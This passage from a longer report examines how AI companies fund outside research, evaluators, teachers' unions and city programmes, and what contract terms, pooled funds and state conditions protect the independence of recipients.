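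SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a post on an independent blog, objects to the timing of the applications, which opened three weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically moves users into that version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The company planned to finish the rollout in Australia on 8 September, the day applications opened.

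Because of that order of events, researchers missed a chance to compare teenagers who had the product with similar teenagers who didn't have it yet. The product reached some countries only about three weeks before others, which is a short time for measuring anything about teenagers' development, and the gap had closed before anyone could apply for money to study it. OpenAI could have funded the researchers first and then staggered the launch over several months. Researchers would now need the company's records to reconstruct the comparison.

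OpenAI made a smaller commitment with better terms in November. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, it pledged $2 million to an international research network, partly to develop shared ways of measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. The network's research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI could have put the same two conditions in its September rules at no cost.

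### Company money for technical safety research

Companies also pay for outside work on how to test and control AI systems. The companies have less reason to fear the results of this work, because a method that makes models easier to control helps whoever builds them. Three programmes provide much of the money.

| Programme | Amount | Who selects | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | First an independent administrator, now the companies' own association | No public terms |
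| Alignment Project | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Expert reviewers and a board, in a process led by a UK government institute | Grantees, with any restrictions set case by case |
| AI Resilience | More than $130 million in grants near completion in mid-2026 | The OpenAI Foundation, which has not described its process | No public terms |

The AI Safety Fund was created in October 2023 with backing from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropists and foundations. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. The fund initially had some distance from the companies because the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered it independently, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum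 took over the fund's administration, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

In December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was at least $450,000, far above OpenAI's mental-health awards. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. Meridian was still in charge when the call for proposals went out in late 2024, so it is unclear how much the Forum, the companies' association, influenced the choices. The Forum will manage the remaining money and plans to spend it on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles.

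The Alignment Project has more separation between donors and grantees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies as partners. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached a second stage and 60 won grants. OpenAI supplied $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total funding, and says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process. This is believable because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals, and its money allowed more of them to go ahead.

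The rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) leave donors some room for influence. Institute staff help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but cannot sit on the panel that assesses them, though some funders may add their own scoring methods. Restrictions on publishing depend on the project and its funder, so two scientists in the same programme could have different publishing rights. Researchers own what they invent, but the programme gets a free licence to use it and can pass that licence on. Grantees cannot spend the money on lobbying, and most receive it monthly in arrears, after reporting on their progress.

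The Project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted his role at OpenAI when the programme began. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, one of the 60 grantees. Neither connection proves favouritism, since the published rules do not list the advisory board among those who choose grants. But the Project could easily publish who stepped aside from which decision.

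Continuity of funding may be a bigger problem. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said a second round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme is far larger than the other two and has the fewest published rules. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba listed four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would share them publicly soon. On 1 October, the Foundation's website still linked to his essay as the programme's latest news.

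Wojciech Zaremba runs the programme and is one of the few OpenAI co-founders still at the company, as WTOP reported. His position matters far more for the "independent institutions to evaluate model safety" that he wants to support than for a grant to improve indoor air filters, because some of the models would be OpenAI's. The Foundation has also backed work by the Child Mind Institute, a children's mental-health charity, on tools for measuring young people's mental health while they use chatbots. Researchers need such tools to study harm, but a choice of measures that made harm harder to see would affect every later study that used them, so the institute should publish its methods for others to check.

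### How evaluators handle payment and access

Independent evaluators work more closely with companies than most academics do, because they test particular models and often need access to them before release. Evaluators differ in their policies on company money and access.

METR relies on donations instead of fees. It says on its Every.org fundraising page, *METR*, that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This seems stricter than its earlier practice. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

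The rule does not remove every conflict of interest. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it promises to use its reports on those companies to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Barnes listed free model access from companies among METR's conflicting incentives.

Access can give a company more control over an evaluator than a grant would, because an evaluator can find another donor but only the company can provide its unreleased models. OpenAI paid nothing for METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, but its communications and legal staff required the right to review and approve the report because METR had seen sensitive information. METR disclosed this requirement and said that its other published reports had not been subject to it.

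Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, accepted payment from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI commissioned and owns most of the set. Epoch revealed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. One of Epoch's leaders later said that the contract had barred earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI can see most of the problems and solutions, and it withholds some to check for cheating. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy made people doubt a result they might otherwise have accepted.

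Other evaluators receive company money through a shared fund, the AI Safety Fund. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, both won grants from it in December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a permanent fund of this kind, on the grounds that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to pay for all the testing AI needs.

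### What sponsorship does to results in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on company-funded research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often and reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often.

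The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably comes from other choices, such as testing a company's drug against a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

These figures apply only loosely to AI grants. Drug companies often design and run the trials they sponsor, whereas OpenAI's grantees propose their own studies, which should reduce the bias. But drug companies have to register many trials in advance and give regulators their data. Nobody requires this of a study of ChatGPT, so an unwelcome result could more easily go unpublished. The review's estimate for harms is also its least certain. It was 1.37, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to tell whether sponsorship makes a product look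 safer.

Research on social media is a closer comparison. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the studies they examined in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties were not disclosed. Research with industry ties also got more attention from the press and policymakers, and was less likely to focus on the effects of the platforms' own features. This does not prove that the ties changed anyone's agenda, because scientists who work with companies may have already preferred other topics. Still, the pattern resembles OpenAI's first list of topics, which included many on users' language but none on how often the product causes illness.

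Two studies from 2025 measure companies' place in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, by Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and those papers increasingly cited one another. Citations don't measure honesty, though, and companies may simply fund the best researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. The companies' papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and few covered problems that appear once people use the products, such as addictive features. That study covers companies' own research, but their grants for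 outside work follow a similar pattern. The three technical programmes have far more money than OpenAI's grants on mental health and adolescents.

Together, these studies give more reason to worry about which questions companies fund than about grantees faking answers. They would support a rule that someone other than the company chooses the topics, but they give much less reason to think a particular funded finding is wrong.

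### Giving 3–5% of research budgets to independent study

Matias and Epps want AI companies to spend 3–5% of their annual research budgets on independent safety science, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser. The model is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. In 1990, its American leaders set aside that share of their research budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. This let scholars study issues such as genetic discrimination before cheap testing arrived, and in 2008 Congress passed a law against such discrimination by employers and health insurers.

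A 3–5% share of research and development spending would be far larger than today's grants. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, so its share for those six months would have been $200–335 million, enough for 310 to 520 grants of the median federal size. The mental-health programme was about 0.03% of the same spending.

A budget that large would create problems. The field does not have hundreds of teams ready to run long clinical studies, so the budget would have to grow over several years. If most specialists depended on this funding, journals and courts would struggle to find experts without financial ties to AI companies. The companies would also argue over what counts as research, since much of their spending goes to computing power for training models.

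The genome programme was not fully independent either. The agencies that ran the project also awarded the ethics grants, and Matias and Epps say the programme worked best when researchers were free to challenge the genomics establishment. But those agencies spent public money and had no product to sell. An AI company that kept control of its 5% would have a much stronger interest in the results, so the proposal needs someone else to award the grants, perhaps a jointly funded institute. It would also need a separate promise of data access, because more money would not give researchers access to ChatGPT's records.

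Companies can abandon voluntary percentage pledges. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to an internal team working on the control of highly capable AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, never received it. Outside scientists would find it harder than OpenAI's own staff to check whether they had received 3% of a budget that the company does not publish in detail.

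## What do unions and other partners gain and give up in joint programmes?

A company that makes a grant usually owes the recipient nothing more once it has paid. In a joint programme, the company contributes money, software or engineers, while its partner contributes staff, a way to reach members and a trusted name. Common Sense Media, for example, lent its name to OpenAI's ballot initiative. The terms may also restrict the company, for example by limiting what it does with schoolchildren's data.

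A union can easily undervalue its name because lending it does no immediate harm. A teacher is more likely to sign up for an AI course run by her union than for one run by a software company. But if the company later behaves badly, the union has to criticise its own business partner, and members may ask why it vouched for the company. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on whether the company agrees to change something or only supplies products it already wanted people to use.

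### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025 with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). AI companies pledged $23 million over five years, according to Klein (2025) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*. The AFT said the academy would open a centre in Manhattan, then expand to train 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of the national workforce.

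OpenAI is giving $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering help, computing and advice, according to its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025). The New York Times reported that Microsoft had pledged $12.5 million and Anthropic $500,000. Microsoft therefore supplies more than half of the money.

The AFT kept control of the teaching. The Independent reported that educators would design and lead the courses, that the courses would include tools from several companies, and that the union would own the materials. In March, Education Week (2026) described teachers training other teachers with limited support from the developers. Two months later the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, though she negotiated the deal and has a stake in its reputation. Owning the materials still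 protects the union, because it could keep teaching the courses if a funder left.

The companies can still influence what teachers learn to use. OpenAI promised course developers early access to its education tools, credits to build their own, and help connecting them to the academy's platform and to schools' systems. A course designer with free OpenAI credits will probably build examples with OpenAI's models, even if nobody asks her to. The People-First grants, by contrast, let recipients choose any AI tool or none.

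Fortune (2025) described the companies' benefit as an opportunity to "make inroads into schools". They are paying $23 million for 400,000 teachers, or $57.50 per teacher, and the AFT expects those teachers to reach 7.2 million students. At a hypothetical licence price of $20 per student per year, the companies would take in $23 million if schools bought one-year licences for 16% of those students. Nobody has shown that the academy increases sales, but it could be a sensible marketing expense even if the companies never influence the curriculum.

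Weingarten told Fortune that the union approached the companies ("We went to them — they didn't come to us") and that nobody else was helping. On launch day, the AFT told supporters that the Trump administration was hostile to public education. The administration was also urging companies to pay for AI training. The union could set conditions early because it approached the companies first, but its lack of other funders made it harder to walk away if they refused.

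The AFT had dealt with technology companies before on different terms. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a labour blog, describes a deal in which the union paid GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. According to the post, there was little discussion of that deal inside or outside the union. The union could stop paying GPTZero because it was a customer, whereas the companies pay for the academy and can withdraw their money.

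Some critics reject the academy whatever its terms. Cherkin and Champney, in *An Uncomfortable Union*, argue that nobody can use AI ethically because companies built their models on plagiarised work. A teacher who agrees would want the union to refuse the money even if it controlled the curriculum. Weingarten's concerns are narrower. In Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), she named safety, privacy and the effect on children's thinking, and said the union had gone to companies for basic rules because federal law had none.

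### The privacy standard for schools

Those rules took longer to win than control of the curriculum. Education Week (2026) reported in May that Weingarten had complained that the companies were slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. Their reluctance suggests that meeting the standards would be a burden for them.

On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement with ten principles. The company may not train AI models on data from students or teachers, except for narrow safety purposes. It may not sell the data or offer students features that simulate friendship. Districts control how long Microsoft keeps their data, and Microsoft must tell them about a breach within 72 hours.

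Microsoft must also pay, within 12 months, for a peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups of students. The academy or an independent academic institution will choose the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. Microsoft may not edit or delay the findings. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers gave researchers much weaker protections than the union obtained from Microsoft.

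Anthropic followed on 10 November. The standard automatically covers the company's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which relies on the union's account. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) also reports that it would apply to existing agreements. But the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction agreed with Anthropic refers to customers who have "opted in", so a district would be wise to get confirmation in writing. A teacher who signs up for the free product on her own may not be covered, because the standard applies to use under an agreement with a school or district.

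OpenAI does not appear to have signed. It offers districts in 16 states a separate, standard privacy agreement for ChatGPT for Teachers. Under the academy's rules, a company that cannot meet the standard may not serve the academy. If OpenAI does not sign, the union will have to decide whether to apply that rule to a funder that pledged $10 million.

### How much the standard binds the companies

A district can enforce the standard only once the terms are in its own contract, as Fortune (2026) noted of the Microsoft deal. It can then end the contract or seek damages if the company breaks the terms and fails to fix the breach. In its *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, Microsoft invites any American school to add the terms. Small districts without a lawyer are the least likely to add them, though they may need the protection most.

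The agreement has other limits:

- It covers only AI products designed mainly for education. A general office assistant or search tool falls outside it, even if a school pays for it and students use it every day.
- It lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice. The ban on training models with data already collected is permanent.
- Microsoft can use technical data about how people use its products to improve them, once it has removed identifying details. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points to research showing that AI can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data.
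- Microsoft had no independent certification of how it manages AI when it signed, and aims to get one by the end of 2027. About two thirds of the two-year term will have passed by then.

The academy's role is awkward because it can withdraw recognition from the company that supplies most of its money. The standard describes itself as a "seal of excellence", which makes it valuable to a company selling to schools. If Microsoft broke the rules, the academy would first have to give it a reasonable time to fix the problem and consult its senior staff. In most cases the academy would also have to let Microsoft comment on any public statement about its removal at least five business days before issuing it. Microsoft could not veto the statement, and the clause does not stop Weingarten from criticising the company on other matters. But to warn parents quickly, a union would have to show that the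 harm was continuing.

The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) makes the conflict of interest its main charge. The outlet is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict is real. The district's separate right to enforce the terms reduces it. For example, a school board in Ohio with the terms in its contract can act against Microsoft even if the academy would prefer to keep quiet.

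Josh Golin of Fairplay, who had refused to join OpenAI's child-safety coalition, objected that the deal "places an unfair burden on schools", according to Common Dreams. He wanted legislators to set industry-wide rules that attorneys general and families could enforce. Weingarten also wants legislation and presents the agreement as a stopgap. The agreement could weaken the case for a law if legislators decide that the problem is solved, or strengthen it by showing that companies can meet the requirements.

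### The AFT's campaign against AI for young children

The AFT has kept opposing some of what its funders want to sell. In a May 2026 speech, Weingarten called for schools to ban direct student use of AI in elementary school, ban screens through second grade, and keep children under 16 away from social companion chatbots. When the AFT announced the Microsoft agreement, it also praised New York City's schools for banning screens and AI in the younger years.

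The city's ban went further than the union's proposal, stopping students in elementary, middle and most high schools from using AI tools for a year. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, announced the privacy agreement with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and still supported the ban. This is strong evidence that the academy's money did not buy the union's support for AI in classrooms. Less than two weeks later, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), Weingarten urged officials to make safety as important as innovation.

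The ban also helps explain why Microsoft signed. The country's largest school system had just banned AI tools for most students, so any company selling to schools had a reason to reassure parents. The partnership gave the union a place to negotiate, but some of the union's leverage came from districts' power to refuse the products.

The academy may eventually help the companies return to the city's classrooms. Mulgrew told Education Week that teachers already trained in AI should examine the materials before the city considers lifting the ban. That would give teachers a rare say over classroom technology. But teachers trained in a company-funded programme would then be helping to judge the companies' products, so it matters that the union controls what they learn.

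### The AFL-CIO's agreement with Microsoft

The AFT traces the idea for its academy to an earlier deal between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, to which the AFT belongs. Microsoft and the federation jointly announced the deal on 11 December 2023, with three stated goals: to teach labour leaders and workers about AI, to bring workers' views into its development, and to shape public policy on skills.

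The more unusual part was a "neutrality framework" for workers who wanted to organise. An employer that agrees to neutrality does not campaign against a union while its staff decide whether to form one. American companies often fight unionisation hard, so neutrality can be worth much more to a union than a training course. GeekWire described the agreement as part of Microsoft's public campaign to set itself apart from its rivals on AI and jobs.

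Microsoft's obligations are less clear. Social Europe pointed out that the two sides had not published the precise terms, and that the partnership did not seem to be a binding contract. *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI* (Davalos and Eidelson, 2023) described the neutrality terms as a "template", which suggests that individual unions would still have to turn them into their own agreements.

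| | AFT's school standard | AFL-CIO's neutrality framework |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public | Not public |
| Legal force | Binding contract | Apparently not binding |
| Who can enforce it | The academy, and districts that include it in their contracts | Unclear |
| What outsiders can check | Contract terms, certificates, the independent study | Whether Microsoft fights a union drive |
| Duration | Two years, renewable | Unclear |

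Microsoft's older agreement with the Communications Workers of America, an AFL-CIO member, is a better guide to the value of neutrality. It covered video-game workers. Verdict describes the company's commitment at Activision Blizzard, a games company it was buying, as legally binding. In March 2024 about 600 Activision testers formed a union, which Microsoft recognised. Testers at ZeniMax, another of its games companies, won their first contract in 2025. These results are easy to verify, but they came from the earlier agreement, so they do not show that the AFL-CIO framework added much.

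Neutrality also leaves Microsoft free to cut jobs. The company announced about 15,000 cuts between May and July 2025. A union can bargain over severance or the use of AI, but neutrality only gives workers a fairer chance to form one.

The AFL-CIO offered Microsoft help with legislation, which is riskier than lending its name. SHRM's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI* reports that they agreed to jointly propose and support policies on workers' skills and economic support. Both can easily favour more training. Employers and unions are more likely to disagree about limits on software that monitors, disciplines or dismisses workers, and a federation that spent its time on training might neglect those limits.

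That does not seem to have happened in 2025. The AFL-CIO opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Lobbyists for Microsoft and other large technology companies were pressing senators to pass it, according to the Financial Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The federation's California branch sponsored SB 7, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. That month the AFL-CIO published its own agenda on AI, which included stronger bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses at work.

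The AFL-CIO fought for laws that Microsoft's lobbyists or other employers opposed. It could do so because its income comes mainly from member unions' dues. Purifoy (2023), in *Microsoft AI Deal With AFL-CIO Is Step to Broader Standards*, reported that observers thought the deal might set national standards for AI at work. But the deal's terms are unpublished, so other unions cannot copy them or hold their own employers to them. The AFT's standard is easier to spread, and Anthropic adopted it two months after Microsoft did.

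### A $50 million programme for cities

On 14 October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million programme to help cities around the world use AI in public services. It offers grants of $500,000 to $2 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects if all the money goes to grants. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the oldest American philanthropies, does not need OpenAI's money the way the AFT needed funders for its academy.

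Nonprofits and other civil-society institutions apply, and they must work with a city government. The funders therefore choose among cities that already have a willing local partner able to write a proposal. This is practical, but it may leave out cities where officials are wary of AI or where local groups have no staff to spare.

Rockefeller brings experience and credibility with city governments. In 2023, it held a meeting with OpenAI for more than 40 civic leaders. It then supported an AI system that warns Rio de Janeiro residents about floods; a project that forecasts dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia; and one that helps Cape Town residents communicate with the city. Residents may value these services regardless of who gains commercially.

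OpenAI also gains, because officials who might distrust an approach from a technology company have less reason to distrust one from Rockefeller. The company and its foundation are also close in this work. The company took part in the 2023 meeting, and Anna Makanju, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's work with civil society, previously led the company's global affairs.

The programme invites cities' partners to use "frontier AI", the most advanced models. OpenAI makes some of these, as do Anthropic and Google. Before accepting a grant, a nonprofit should check that it may use a competitor's model, or a free one that the city can run itself. A flood-warning system built around one company's software could be expensive to move after the grant ends, when the city would be paying for it. City officials who want to limit what a supplier does with residents' data should put those limits in the city's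 own contract, as school districts can do with the AFT's standard.

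## Which rules protect a group that takes company money?

The teachers' union could bind Microsoft with a contract because Microsoft wanted access to schools. Most groups that take money from an AI company have much less to bargain with. Their protection depends on their own rules and on how the funder organises its giving.

### Refusing or limiting the money

A group that refuses company money has no company grant to lose. Greenpeace, the environmental group, takes no money from companies or governments and can rely mainly on individual donations because it has millions of supporters. A three-person nonprofit working on AI law will probably depend on a few wealthy donors, some of whom made their money in technology.

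A refusal policy also has to specify which donors and kinds of support it covers. A promise to take nothing from AI companies leaves open gifts from a company's foundation, its employees and its early investors, as well as free software. METR, for example, turns down donations from employees of the leading companies but accepts free access to their models. And if the groups most critical of AI companies all refuse, the money goes to less critical ones.

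A group can instead limit how much of its income comes from one donor. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 call set such a limit by capping grants at 10% of a group's budget. But if a charity with a $2 million budget takes 10% from each of four AI companies, it gets $800,000 from firms that may all oppose the same bill, even though no single company could close it by withdrawing funding. A cap on income from the whole industry would protect the charity better.

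US tax law also sets a rough cap on reliance on a single donor. Many public charities must show that at least a third of their support over five years comes from the public or the government, and a large donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. But gifts from many other public charities count in full, so a charity that relied heavily on the OpenAI Foundation might still pass. Caps are also hard for new groups to meet, because a group's first donor supplies all of its income.

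### A written right to criticise

A grant agreement can explicitly protect the recipient's right to criticize the funder. A good clause would let the recipient publish without the funder's review, testify against or sue the funder, join any coalition, and show the agreement to anyone who asks. Microsoft accepted part of this when it agreed not to edit or delay the study of its school products. PICO California's director reported no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. That is nearly as good, though a nervous board would find a written right more reassuring than a contract that doesn't mention criticism.

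No such clause can make a company renew a grant, so the payment schedule matters as much as the wording. If a group is due $300,000 in three equal yearly instalments and criticises its funder after the first, it could lose the remaining $200,000 if the funder can cancel. If the funder pays everything at the start, the group risks only the next grant. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of up to three years and promises to pay them at the start where feasible.

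### Disclosure, and why it may not be enough

The public can look up a group's funders on its website, but partners need to know who they are before agreeing to be named as supporters. Some members of OpenAI's child-safety coalition learned who funded it only after they had joined.

Some American institutions require groups to disclose funding when they try to influence a decision, but the rules miss most company grants. The Supreme Court requires outside groups that file briefs to identify anyone who paid for the brief, other than the group, its members and its lawyers. The brief doesn't have to name a company that pays only for the group's office and general staff. Nongovernmental witnesses before House of Representatives committees must report certain government grants and contracts, but no equivalent rule requires them to report a grant from OpenAI or Anthropic. A committee could close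 this gap by asking witnesses to list any large gift from a company with an interest in the bill.

Even when advisers fully disclose a conflict of interest, people may not discount their advice by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they could hide this incentive, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Volunteers who were told of the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but they still guessed higher than those who weren't told. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

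The experiment suggests that a legislator who reads "funded by OpenAI" will not know how far to adjust for the funding, though guessing coins is very different from testifying on a bill, and a charity has a reputation to lose. Disclosure works better when the legislator can also hear from a group the company does not fund.

### Intermediaries and pooled funds

Letting an independent body choose who receives a company's money protects a grantee only if that body makes the final decision on every grant. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three American tobacco companies founded in 1988, shows how companies can keep control of some grants. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, but tobacco executives approved others, known as "special-reviewed" projects. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found in 1996 that the special-reviewed projects were more likely to concern second-hand smoke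 and to support the industry's position. The center closed under the companies' 1998 legal settlement with the states.

A prospective grantee should ask whether a company can add projects after the reviewers have finished, and who takes over if the intermediary closes. When the AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator in 2025, the companies' own association took over.

A pooled fund combines several donors' money, so a grantee that offends one of them does not lose all its funding. If ten donors contribute equally, one withdrawal costs the pool 10%. But that protection is weak when all ten belong to the same industry and dislike the same research. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, addressed this by taking money from both an industry and its regulator.

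The institute began in 1980, when carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were fighting over the health effects of exhaust fumes and distrusted each other's science. They agreed that each would pay about half of the institute's costs and that its board would have no ties to either side. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired. One committee of scientists chose the studies, another reviewed the finished work, and the institute published the results regardless of which sponsor they helped.

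The institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had linked fine particles in the air to premature death, and the EPA relied on it to tighten its limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for outside researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Companies that opposed the limits then found it much harder to dismiss the study, because industry had helped pay for the reanalysis.

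This independence had drawbacks. The reanalysis took about three years, taxpayers covered half of the budget, and either sponsor could stop paying. The institute also makes no policy recommendations, which is reasonable for a research body but impossible for an advocacy group. The model would suit studies of chatbots and teenagers' mental health much better than it would suit PICO California.

Humanity AI is a pooled grant fund with no company sponsors. Ten philanthropies founded it, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, and it says its budget is $500 million over five years. It is a project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages giving for other donors. Its $10 million open call offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, so it could fund between ten and about 130 groups.

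Humanity AI's rules are nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. It excludes projects mainly about AI literacy or getting people to adopt AI tools, but it will fund workers to fight surveillance software or organise for enforceable standards. It also accepts projects that operate under another charity's tax status, which the OpenAI Foundation excluded from its first call, so a new campaign group has a realistic chance of funding.

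Those rules also reflect an agenda, since a charity that wants to spread a useful AI tool would struggle to qualify. The donors are not entirely separate from the industry either. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and that company has long earned most of its revenue from Google. But none of the founding philanthropies is a leading AI developer, and no single one appears to control the pool.

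### Money the company cannot take back

An endowment is a sum that a donor gives permanently, for the recipient to invest and spend over many years. The donor can complain about how the recipient spends it but has no further payments to withhold. The Ford Foundation, one of Humanity AI's backers, began with shares in the Ford Motor Company and had sold the last of them by 1974. Two years later Henry Ford II resigned from its board, complaining that the foundation showed too little appreciation for the capitalism that had created it, but he could not cut off its funding.

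State pressure produced the same separation in California's health-insurer conversions, which OpenAI's opponents took as their model. In 1993 the nonprofit Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and kept about 80% of the shares. It argued that it did not owe the public a new charity because it was still a nonprofit. Regulators, legislators and consumer groups disagreed. After a three-year dispute, the charitable assets, worth more than $3 billion, went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation.

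These foundations were independent because they had boards separate from the insurer's, sold down their WellPoint shares, and invested the proceeds elsewhere. The California Endowment also became a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule applies to it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that those fights had established the principle that nonprofit assets belong to the public, not to founders or executives.

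In exchange, the foundations gave up future growth and power over the business. WellPoint's share price rose several times over in the following decade, so they would have earned more by selling their early shares later. Neither foundation could stop WellPoint from raising premiums, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can in principle stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. If California had copied the insurer model exactly, charities would have had money much less tied to the company, but no charity would have controlled OpenAI.

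### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the nonprofit in control and attached conditions. The 20 concessions that Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts are mainly about safety and governance, but several affect grantmaking indirectly:

- The nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. The company therefore has no formal power to dismiss the people who award grants.
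- The nonprofit keeps access to the company's research, intellectual property and operational resources, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. This saves it money but ties its daily work more closely to the company.
- Members of the nonprofit's board must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior company staff must do so every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of any change that would restrict its governance rights.

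The California Attorney General also said the concessions he secured would ensure that charitable assets serve "their intended purpose". That gives the state grounds to act if the Foundation spends charitable money for the company's private benefit. It protects grantees much less, because OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and almost any respectable grant fits that purpose. A board could stay within it while funding orchestras and food banks for years and never funding a critic.

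No known condition sets a minimum payout, gives outsiders a vote on grants or protects a grantee that criticises the company. This is unsurprising, because the officials were reviewing a corporate restructuring. They took independent financial advice on whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit. This partly answers the coalition's complaint that no independent appraiser had confirmed that it was fair, though a public valuation would have answered it better.

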